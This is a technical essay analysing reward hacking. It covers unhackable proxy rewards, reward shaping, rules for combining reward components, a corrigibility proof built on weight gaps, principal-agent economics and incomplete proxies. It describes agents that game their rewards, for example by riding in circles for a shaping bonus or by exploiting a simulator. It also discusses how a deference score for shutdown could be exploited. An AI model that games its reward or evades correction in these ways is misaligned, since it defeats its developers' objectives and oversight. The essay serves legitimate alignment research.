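The proxy is a simplification because it merges the bottom two policies and keeps the rest in order. No non-trivial proxy can merge the middle two, settling in B and never moving. For any reward function in this system, twice the return of settling in A plus twice that of settling in B equals three times the return of never moving plus that of always moving. If the middle two tie, the return of settling in A must therefore be halfway between their shared return and that of always moving. Settling in A can then stay at the bottom only if all four policies tie, which makes the proxy trivial. A different proxy could merge the top two policies, but no non-trivial proxy can merge the top pair and the bottom pair at the same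 time.

Under Theorem 3, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2. D is the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and T is the number of independent directions between policies that already tie under the true reward. Existing ties restrict the choice of proxy because the proxy has to preserve them. In the two-state system D is 2, so a non-trivial simplification exists if and only if the true reward has no ties. The published statement counts independent visit-count vectors instead of differences between them, which gives 3 here and would wrongly allow a simplification when the true reward already has a tie.

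These guarantees can fail when the system gains one more policy. Suppose the two-state system can also choose at random at the start, settling in A with probability 98% and always moving with probability 2%. This mixture has a return of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 on both rewards. Switching from never moving to the mixture raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.08 but lowers the true return from 1.2 to 1.08. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, the guarantees may or may not hold, depending on which policies the system can mix.

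Every real network has a finite policy set, because computers store its weights with limited precision, but this helps little in practice. When a set contains a huge number of policies with nearly equal returns, a tiny change to the true reward is enough to make two of them tie. The proxy that Theorem 2 guarantees may therefore be almost identical to the true reward, and the designer would need to know the true reward to construct it.

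### Added components that never change the ranking

The equivalent rewards that Theorem 1 permits can look very different. Developers often add a bonus for intermediate progress, called reward shaping, because the real reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from. An agent can exploit a careless bonus. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

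Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose states A, B and C have potentials of 1, 2 and 4, and there is no discounting. Moving from A to B earns +1, from B to C +2, and from C back to A −3, so a full loop earns nothing.

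The cancellation also holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the three bonuses are 0.8, 1.6 and −3.1. Circling forever from A gives a discounted total of −1, as does staying in A forever, which earns −0.1 per step. On any endless path, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving −Φ(start). The policy has no influence on the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount (*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2022). If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero, or a policy could gain by finishing in a high-potential state.

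Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, for a bonus that has to work with every base reward, preserving the optimal policy is equivalent to preserving the whole ranking of policies. If the base reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal and must remain so after the bonus is added. The bonus alone must therefore give every policy the same return, so adding it to any other reward shifts all returns equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

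According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), only two other changes to a reward preserve its ranking of policies. One is to multiply it by a positive number. The other, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Together with Theorem 1, this means that the non-trivial unhackable proxies on the set of all policies are exactly the rewards produced by applying any combination of these three changes to the true reward. Redistribution is the least robust of the three, because the ranking can change if the outcome probabilities change after training.

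Shaping extends to rewards with several components, which Mannion, Devlin and colleagues study in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If each component has its own potential and the components are combined in a weighted sum, the aggregate return also shifts by the same constant for every policy.

But shaping can't make a brevity reward safe. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and a potential-based bonus gives every complete response to that prompt the same total bonus, whereas a brevity reward has to score shorter responses higher. The potential-based bonus may still help a model learn from partial responses, but if a method such as GRPO scores only whole responses, subtracting the group average cancels the bonus.

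### Capping the objective

Another idea is to stop rewarding improvement beyond some point by using the objective min(J, c), the smaller of the true expected return J and a constant c. If one policy has a higher J than another, its capped value is at least as high, so this objective never reverses the order of two policies. It isn't trivial if some policies fall below c, and it isn't equivalent to J if policies with different returns above c tie. It seems to be exactly what Theorem 1 rules out.

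The theorem still holds, because min(J, c) is not the expected return of any ordinary reward function. Suppose c is 2 and two policies have true returns of 1 and 3. Their capped values are 1 and 2, so an ordinary reward function with those returns would have to give a fair coin flip between the policies a return of 1.5. But the coin flip has a true return of 2, so its capped value is also 2.

Capping each episode's return doesn't achieve the same thing. One policy might earn 2 every time, while another earns 0 or 6 with equal probability. Their true returns average 2 and 3, but capping each episode at 2 changes the averages to 2 and 1. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the capped average and lowers the true one, so the pair of true and capped returns is hackable.

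The larger problem is that computing min(J, c) requires J, and a designer who knew J would hardly need a proxy. Capping the proxy's expected return is feasible, but the proxy can still mislead the optimiser. When all policies are allowed, the policies below the cap still contain an open set. By Theorem 1, unless the proxy is trivial or equivalent to a non-trivial true reward, some switch from one of those policies to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

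### Is the definition too strict?

A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if the reversal is tiny or involves policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict".

The size of the reversal matters in practice. Suppose two components each range from 0 to 1 and the true weights are (1, 1). With proxy weights of (2, 1), a change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by almost 0.5 points. With (1.1, 1), it can't lower it by more than about 0.09. Both proxies are hackable, but a designer might accept the second. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar tolerance for errors in a system's model of its environment. The definition based on a reference policy, described earlier, also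 relaxes the requirement.

It is harder to account for how likely hacking is. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. Many of these are harmless, because an optimiser that follows the proxy is unlikely to find them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, as Skalse and colleagues point out. A hackable pair of reward functions also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

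They ignore likelihood because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through. Deep reinforcement learning often ends in policies that are far from optimal, so a guarantee about the optimal policy alone would not cover them. Better optimisation can also change behaviour abruptly. In one case, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

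Even policies with a low proxy return can matter if they are simple. A model may find one early in training, when the true reward is high and the proxy still has room to rise. Developers who see both numbers improve up to that point may trust the proxy, and further optimisation then lowers the true reward. A definition that discounted such policies because of their low proxy return would miss this case. Weighting reversals by their likelihood instead would require estimating how probable each sequence of policies is during training, which Skalse and colleagues leave to future work.

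## Does it matter how the components are combined?

Most results so far concern weighted sums, in which a gain in one component offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. Other aggregation rules change that rate or prevent the offsetting. A designer can take the geometric mean or the minimum of the components, require some of them to reach a threshold, or rank them in strict order of priority.

### How far one component can lift the aggregate

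Suppose every component runs from 0 to 1, and a policy exploits one component, scoring 1 on it and b on each of the others. If the weights add up to 1 and the exploited component has weight w, the weighted sum is w + (1 − w)b, which is still w when b is zero. The geometric mean, the K-th root of the product of the K components, is b^((K − 1)/K), which falls to zero with b. The minimum is b, so the perfect score on the exploited component doesn't raise the combined reward.

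The exploiter beats a balanced response that scores 0.6 on each of three components if b is above 0.40 under the mean, 0.46 under the geometric mean, or 0.60 under the minimum. The table shows three exploiters with values of b on either side of these limits.

| Response | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Exploiter (1, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.467 | 0.342 | 0.200 |
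| Exploiter (1, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.633 | 0.587 | 0.450 |
| Exploiter (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.500 |

The mean ranks only the first exploiter below the balanced response. The geometric mean ranks the first two below it, and the minimum ranks all three below it.

A constraint rejects any response that falls below a floor, instead of penalising it gradually. If the designer maximises the first component and requires the other two to reach 0.4, the rule rejects (1, 0.2, 0.2) but ranks the other two exploiters above the balanced response. A floor of 0.55 would reject all three exploiters. Raising a constrained component above its floor adds no reward, so the floor has to be a level the designer would accept.

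Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, compares responses on the top-ranked component and uses the next one only to break ties. Any lead on the top component therefore outweighs any losses on the others. If the exploited component ranks first, all three exploiters win, even if they score zero on everything else. They all lose if another component ranks first.

These results depend on how the designer scales the scores. Adding 1 to every score leaves the rankings by mean and minimum unchanged, but it changes the ranking by geometric mean. The geometric mean of (2, 1.45, 1.45) is 1.61, which now beats the balanced response's 1.60. If one component runs from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, that component is almost never the lowest, so it hardly affects the minimum.

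### When the stricter rule is wrong

Suppose the true reward is the mean of the three components. Switching from the response (1, 0.5, 0.5) to the balanced response (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) then raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the true reward from 0.667 to 0.600, so the minimum and the mean are a hackable pair. The mean would be a perfect proxy here, although it resists single-component exploitation least. Resistance to exploitation and unhackability are therefore separate properties, and a designer who pursues one can lose the other.

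The geometric mean does no better in general. It ranks the last pair correctly but misranks (1, 0.45, 0.45). For small changes, any smooth rule behaves like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current scores. The geometric mean weights each component in inverse proportion to its score, so at (1, 0.5, 0.5) each low component counts twice as much as the high one. Moving from there to (0.85, 0.55, 0.55) raises the geometric mean from 0.630 to 0.636 but lowers the mean from 0.667 to 0.650. Such trades are available, by the earlier result on proportional weights, wherever the local weights differ from the true ones and the policy can vary its scores freely.

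The right rule for combining the components depends on what the designer wants. If an unsafe response is worthless no matter how correct it is, the minimum of the component scores may be close to the true reward, and the mean is the proxy that can be hacked.

### What weights can reach

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that studies these trade-offs, provides a guarantee that does not depend on a true reward. If all weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy matches it on every component and beats it on at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted sum. Maximising the minimum component does not guarantee Pareto efficiency, because (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) have the same minimum.

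A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy improves one component without lowering another, but such a policy can still exploit the reward function. In the earlier mathematics example, guessing is Pareto-efficient because neither of the other two policies always stays under the length limit. Li and colleagues therefore argue that efficiency among the components is not enough when the true reward is unknown.

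Pareto efficiency covers only the components that someone measures. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to maximise CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its prompt. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another text-image alignment score, by 6.2%, but two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A designer who measured only CLIP and ICT would have seen both improve and missed the fall in the preference scores.

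Ba and colleagues propose a method without a global target. For each prompt, it collects the images that no other sample dominates and trains the model towards them. But an image that scores (1, 0.2, 0.2) belongs to that set if no other sample matches its score of 1 on the first component, so the method needs further safeguards. One is a vision-language model that checks for early signs of degraded images. If it finds any, the method drops the reward component responsible.

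Maximizing a weighted sum can also miss efficient policies. Suppose a system has three policies with average scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No policy dominates another, so all three are efficient. With weights w and 1 − w, the third policy has a weighted score of 0.4 and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

If the system can choose between policies at random, the third policy is no longer efficient. Flipping a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both components. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that the corners of the achievable region are deterministic policies and that mixtures fill the gaps between them. Every efficient point in the filled-in region maximises some weighted sum of the components.

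A weighted sum may still not single out the even coin flip between the two policies. With equal weights, the coin flip earns 0.5, but so does either policy on its own. The minimum of the two averages is highest at the coin flip. *AETDICE* (2026), which treats non-linear objectives of this kind, likewise describes concave rules as promoting balanced averages.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring averages

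The coin flip looks balanced only on average. Each outcome scores zero on one of the components, so it matters whether the designer applies the combining rule before or after averaging.

| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums | Mean, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Researchers call the objective that averages first "scalarised expected returns" and the one that scores each outcome first "expected scalarised returns". Mertens and colleagues illustrate the first with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and speed. The second suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about the outcome of that treatment. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum.

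A designer can also apply the rule at every step. Mertens and colleagues describe workers who handle toxic substances and can be harmed by a high dose in one day, by the total over a month or by the long-run average. A rule applied at only one of these timescales does not cover the other two.

GRPO with an aggregate reward combines each response's components into one score before averaging across responses. When that score is the minimum component, this is stricter than averaging each component first and then taking the minimum. A response's minimum is never higher than any of its components, so if the minimums average 0.6, every component averages at least 0.6. The reverse is not true, as the coin flip shows.

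Rules applied to averages also fall outside ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected sum of one reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on the components. They prove that if a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, produces the same ranking, some weighted sum of the components does too.

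The minimum fails this test for the same reason as the capped objective min(J, c). In the coin-flip example, both deterministic policies have a minimum of 0, so a reward that reproduced the ranking would give them equal returns. Their mixture would then have the same return, but it ranks higher because the minimum is taken after averaging. Apart from degenerate cases, Skalse and Abate also rule out strict priority, counting how many components reach a threshold, and maximising one component subject to a threshold on another.

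The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to rank first, some Markov reward achieves that, but the designer has to know the policy in advance to write the reward down. The theorem also doesn't rule out taking the minimum separately for each response. When a whole response counts as one action, that minimum is an ordinary reward, so the earlier theorem on unhackable pairs applies to it. The earlier theorem technically doesn't cover a minimum of averages, but if the true reward is the mean, that minimum still wrongly ranks average scores of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) above (1, 0.5, 0.5).

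Non-linear rules for combining components can be difficult to use in tasks with several steps. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that non-linear rules can break this split, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives this as the reason many methods cannot apply such rules to whole outcomes. For example, if an agent can earn a point on either of two components and its goal is to raise the lower total, its best action depends on the points it already has, so it must keep track of them.

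### Learning a strict order of priority

Specialised algorithms can pursue some of these objectives directly. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) estimates each action's value separately on every component. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best on the highest-priority component, then narrows these to the actions within τ of the best on the next component, and so on down the list.

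They prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the gap between any two actions' values on any component. They call this condition "quite strong", because nobody knows the gaps beforehand. Taken literally, it excludes ties, so the top component would always pick out a single action and the lower components would never matter. The condition therefore presumably refers only to nonzero gaps.

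For an arbitrary tolerance τ, they bound the eventual shortfall on each of the two highest-priority components by τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1, compared with a maximum return of 100 if each step earns at most 1. They offer no similar bound for lower-priority components. All these results describe the policy at the end of learning, and the agent may behave unsafely before then.

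The experiments ranked a safety cost above task reward. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one of the lexicographic algorithms was the safest tested but earned no task reward. In a traffic simulation, none of the algorithms collided less than an agent acting at random, but they still learned to collect more task reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. The traffic result is worrying for a designer who ranked safety first, because the agents pursued task reward without having achieved safety.

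Constrained methods require the designer to choose a level of safety that the system can attain. Strict priority avoids that choice, but it gives up any amount of task reward for a small gain in safety. Li and colleagues' gated rule gives one component priority in a milder way, by crediting brevity only when the answer is correct.

### Priority through weight gaps

A large weight can't reproduce strict priority if scores vary continuously. With weights of 1,000 and 1, losing 0.0005 points on the top component and gaining one point on the other raises the weighted sum by 0.5. But if the top component can only change in large steps, a large enough weight makes each step outweigh any change in the lower-priority components.

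In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds a proof on this idea. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic one-round game, an assistant sends a message and then either acts at once, shuts itself down, or waits for a human to approve or refuse its plan. Its reward is a weighted sum of five components. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions.

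| Component | Possible scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked | α₁ = 200 |
| Switch access | From −1 to 0, with 0 if the off switch stays as usable as before | α₂ = 120 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 110 |
| Low impact | From −1 to 0, with 0 for no side effects | α₄ = 100 |
| Task reward | From −B to B, here with B = 1 | α₅ = 1 |

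Besides decreasing in this order, the weights have to satisfy three inequalities:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

The proof works only if c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If c is 0.1, the example satisfies all three inequalities (200 > 161, 110 > 51 and 100 > 20).

If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 2 × 200 = 400 points on deference. It could gain at most 2 × 110 points on truthfulness, 100 on impact and 2 on the task, or 322 in total. Waiting therefore scores at least 78 points higher. The condition D > H in Umer and colleagues' proposition is the same kind of comparison, but here the design ensures that the weighted loss exceeds the gain, because the deference score always drops by 2 and every other score has a limit.

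Similar comparisons show that the optimal assistant tells the truth and avoids side effects, provided that a truthful message with no impact is always available. It maximises the task reward only after meeting these requirements. The framework still combines its components into a single number, although Nayebi contrasts it with methods that merge all norms into one learned score. The protection comes from bounded components and large gaps between their weights.

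Corrigible behaviour is not necessarily beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, the human approves everything, and a fully corrigible assistant carries out an action worth −2. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the overseer refuses any action whose expected task utility is lower than that of shutting down, and that shutting down has a non-negative expected value.

### How accurate the components must be

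Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors. It bounds the probability that the assistant acts or shuts down unasked, lies or has an avoidable impact by

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ and the Δs are the safety margins. In the example, the margins are 78 for deference, 118 for truthfulness and 8 for impact, so C is about 0.146.

The planning error in this theorem measures how far the policy falls short of the best value of the exact aggregate, but a developer can only optimise the learned aggregate. If the planning error is measured on the learned aggregate instead, a short calculation shows that the theorem still holds with a 2 in place of the 4. With the 2, keeping the bound on failure below 1% requires a model error of at most about 0.034, even if planning is perfect. The five weights sum to 531, so if the components' errors can all add up, each component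 has to be accurate to about 0.00006.

It must also be that accurate on every possible history. The abstract describes the components as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error. Suppose the truthfulness component scores a lie as true in one case out of a million. Its error there is 2, but its mean-squared error is only 0.000004. An optimiser that finds that case can exploit it repeatedly.

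For tasks with several rounds, each safety margin must also exceed the largest possible effect on later rewards. Nayebi gives this effect as 2M·γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by B. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount factors below 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the paper's own conditions imply a stricter limit. The margin for impact is less than α₄, while the required order and gaps make M greater than 4.5α₄. The margin is therefore large enough only if γ is below 1/10, which means that a reward one round later counts for less than a tenth as much. Skalse and Abate note that practitioners typically use a discount factor of 0.9 or more.

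Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards for higher discount factors, but once the discount factor γ reaches 1/2, no margin can exceed the worst-case effect on later rewards. If clipping keeps each round's reward between −M and M, two choices can differ by at most 2M in that round, while the worst-case effect on later rewards is at least 2M. A guarantee for long tasks would need a tighter argument about how one action affects later rewards.

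Strict priority also makes errors in the top component more serious. If the deference component misclassifies an unauthorised action as waiting, the action scores +1 instead of −1, and the 400-point penalty disappears. The component must therefore correctly classify every way of acting without approval. Nayebi suggests measuring deference in language models by the log-probability of a stop token, which marks the end of a response. That score varies continuously, whereas the proof relies on a fixed drop of 2 points, so small losses of deference could again be worth trading for other rewards. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework shifts the risk of reward hacking to the data and evaluation behind each component, whose quality then determines that risk.

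## What if something that matters is not measured?

An aggregation rule can combine only the scores in the reward. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues implies that leaving out a quality the designer cares about makes the proxy hackable on almost any large policy set. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which depends on what the system gives up to raise the measured scores and on how far the unmeasured quality can fall.

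### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which standardised tests don't measure.

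In the simplest version of the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The teacher earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point of measured performance. If the test has no random error, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's personal costs, is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The best bonus is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

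Suppose test preparation and the unmeasured task are each worth 1 per unit of effort. If each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of the other task, the best bonus is 0.5, and if it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. If the unmeasured task is worth 3 and each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of it, the best bonus is −0.5, a penalty for good test results. If both tasks are worth 1 but support each other, so that each unit of test preparation adds half a unit of the other task, the best bonus is 1.5.

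The formula assumes that the teacher does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Similarly, a language model already has many qualities before reinforcement learning that the reward will omit. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a building contractor can move hours freely between finishing on time and attention to detail, which is essential but can't be measured. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would spend no time on detail, so the best contract is a fixed wage. The equivalent in training would be to leave the measurable quality out of the reward altogether.

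Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That doesn't help when a single response must have all the qualities.

Adding another measure can help, depending on what it responds to. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the employer's objective generally fail to give the best incentives, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. How well such a contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

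### How far an omitted quality can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the outcome can get if a machine optimises an incomplete proxy as far as possible. The model world has L attributes, all of which the designer values, but the proxy depends on fewer than L of them. The true utility U and the proxy both rise with each attribute they include. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, which forces trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum value.

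Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher on the proxy.

An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, so the second theorem concerns total true utility. It requires that, for every level u, the feasible states with a true utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy leaves the true utility at or below u. This guarantee can cover every incomplete proxy only if the condition holds.

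For example, two qualities might both start at 0 and share a fixed resource, so that their sum can't exceed 0. If the proxy measures only the first, the machine lowers the second to its minimum and raises the first by the same amount.

| Floor of the omitted quality | Final true utility, U = (1 − e^(−s₁)) + (1 − e^(−s₂)) | Final true utility, U = s₁ + s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −3 | −18.1 | 0 |
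| −5 | −146.4 | 0 |

In the middle column, each further gain in a quality adds less value and each further loss removes more, so the condition holds and the damage grows quickly as the floor drops. In the last column, a unit of one quality is always worth a unit of another, so the condition fails and the incomplete proxy does no harm.

"Arbitrarily low" has a limited meaning in the theorem because one first chooses how bad the outcome should be and then finds a floor that makes it that bad. Once the floors are fixed, true utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor, so each case has a finite worst loss. If an omitted quality has a limited range, a designer can quantify the possible regret.

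Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. A proxy that adds up only the first two is highest when each reaches 7.07 and the others are 0, which gives a true utility of 14.1. The highest possible true utility is 20, with all four at 5. Optimizing the proxy lowers true utility from 17 to 14.1 for a system that starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), but raises it from 12 to 14.1 for one that starts at 3 on each attribute. Raising a negative attribute towards zero also reduces the sum of squares, which the model's assumptions don't allow, so the example is a better illustration of how proxy and true utility can diverge than of unlimited loss.

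Changing the aggregation rule does not help. The theorems assume a proxy that rises with every measured attribute, so they don't cover a proxy that takes the minimum of those attributes. But the same argument works for the minimum, because the machine can take resources from the omitted attribute and use them to raise all the measured ones a little.

### Keeping the proxy incomplete but safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can be useful if the set-up is changed in certain ways. The simplest change requires the machine to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy then scores the measured attributes exactly as true utility would, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine preserve a large and probably unknown set of attributes.

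The other approach lets people replace the proxy as the world changes. This doesn't help if the machine may behave in the worst possible way, because the machine could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone reacts. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one.

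They then define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient improvement in the proxy raises true utility, as long as the state stays close to where it started. In the two-quality example with diminishing returns, suppose the first quality starts at −1 and the second at +1. Their sensitivities are 2.72 and 0.37, so the designer should measure the first. Optimising it raises true utility from −1.1 to 0, when both qualities are at 0 and their sensitivities are equal. Stopping there gives the best attainable outcome. If the machine continues until the second quality reaches its floor of −3, true utility falls to −18.1.

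People can repeat this step with a new proxy each time, as long as the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often they update the proxy. Combining both approaches, by always measuring the most and least sensitive attributes and holding the rest fixed, leads to the best outcome. All the interactive results require the designer to know how sensitive the omitted attributes are compared with the measured ones. The results are therefore useful for qualities that people can recognise but can't write into a reward. They can't help with qualities nobody has thought of.

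### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the economists' argument back to trained AI systems and claim that hacking is inevitable whatever the training method. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
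- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- Each tool the agent can use adds a quality dimension, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

They intend these to be undeniable, but the first result also needs a more specific model of behaviour. The agent must act as if it divided its effort to maximise a weighted sum of qualities, and each quality must depend only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The effective weights in that sum are

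- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality,
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

Here w is the true weight, r is the weight in the reward, and λ, the alignment gap, is how much the agent pursues the reward rather than the designer's objective. At λ = 0 the agent would pursue only the designer's objective, and at λ = 1 only the reward.

According to Proposition 1, for any gap between 0 and 1, the agent puts no more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and usually less, and the total true value is below the best attainable. In the proof, the ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. The two sets of weights therefore can't be proportional, so the agent's best division of effort differs from the designer's.

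The proposition doesn't give a minimum size for the loss. In an example with two qualities, each has a true weight of 1, but only the first is measured, with a reward weight of 1. Each quality equals twice the square root of the effort spent on it, and the effort budget is 1. Splitting the effort equally gives the highest total value, 2.83. With a gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent divides its effort so that a little more spent on either quality would add the same weighted value. This means 1/√e₁ = 0.5/√e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts spent on the two qualities, so the agent spends four times as much on the first.

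| Alignment gap λ | Effort on measured and unmeasured quality | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 2.68 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.19 | 22.6% |
| close to 1 | 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 29.3% |

Distortion is inevitable in all four rows, but a developer might well accept the first.

Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight, which developers could compute before deployment to see where a system will go wrong. Their corollary that any measured quality with an index below 1 will receive too little effort is incorrect as stated. If the reward weight in the example falls to 0.9 and the gap stays at 0.5, the measured quality has an index of 0.95 but receives 0.78 of the effort instead of the ideal 0.5. Developers have to compare a quality's index with those of the other qualities,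 because all the qualities share one effort budget.

### Does hacking grow without bound as agents gain tools?

The paper's strongest claim is that the severity of hacking rises "structurally and without bound" as agents acquire tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds a quality, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator who measures one quality per tool then covers at most about 18% of them with 10 tools and 2% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They expect this in practice because testing a new tool's interaction with every existing tool takes much more work than adding it.

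The argument's weak step is from falling coverage to growing distortion. The paper bases this step on Proposition 1, which compares the agent's choice with the ideal only at a given level of coverage. The square-root example extends easily to many equally valued qualities, because the agent achieves a fraction of the best value equal to the cosine of the angle between the effective and true weights. The table gives the resulting losses under three assumptions.

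| Share of qualities measured | Gap 0.5, reward weight 1 on each measured quality | Gap 0.5, reward weights add up to the total true weight | Gap close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% | 29% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18.4% | 42% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% | 90% |

With fixed reward weights and a gap of 0.5, the loss peaks at 5.7% as coverage falls, then shrinks towards zero. When almost nothing is measured, almost all the effective weights are the true weights multiplied by the same factor, so the agent mostly follows the designer's objective. The loss grows as coverage falls if the evaluator concentrates the same total reward on fewer qualities, or if the agent has hardly adopted the true objective. The second case may be more realistic for heavy reinforcement learning, but it is an assumption about λ that doesn't follow from the axioms.

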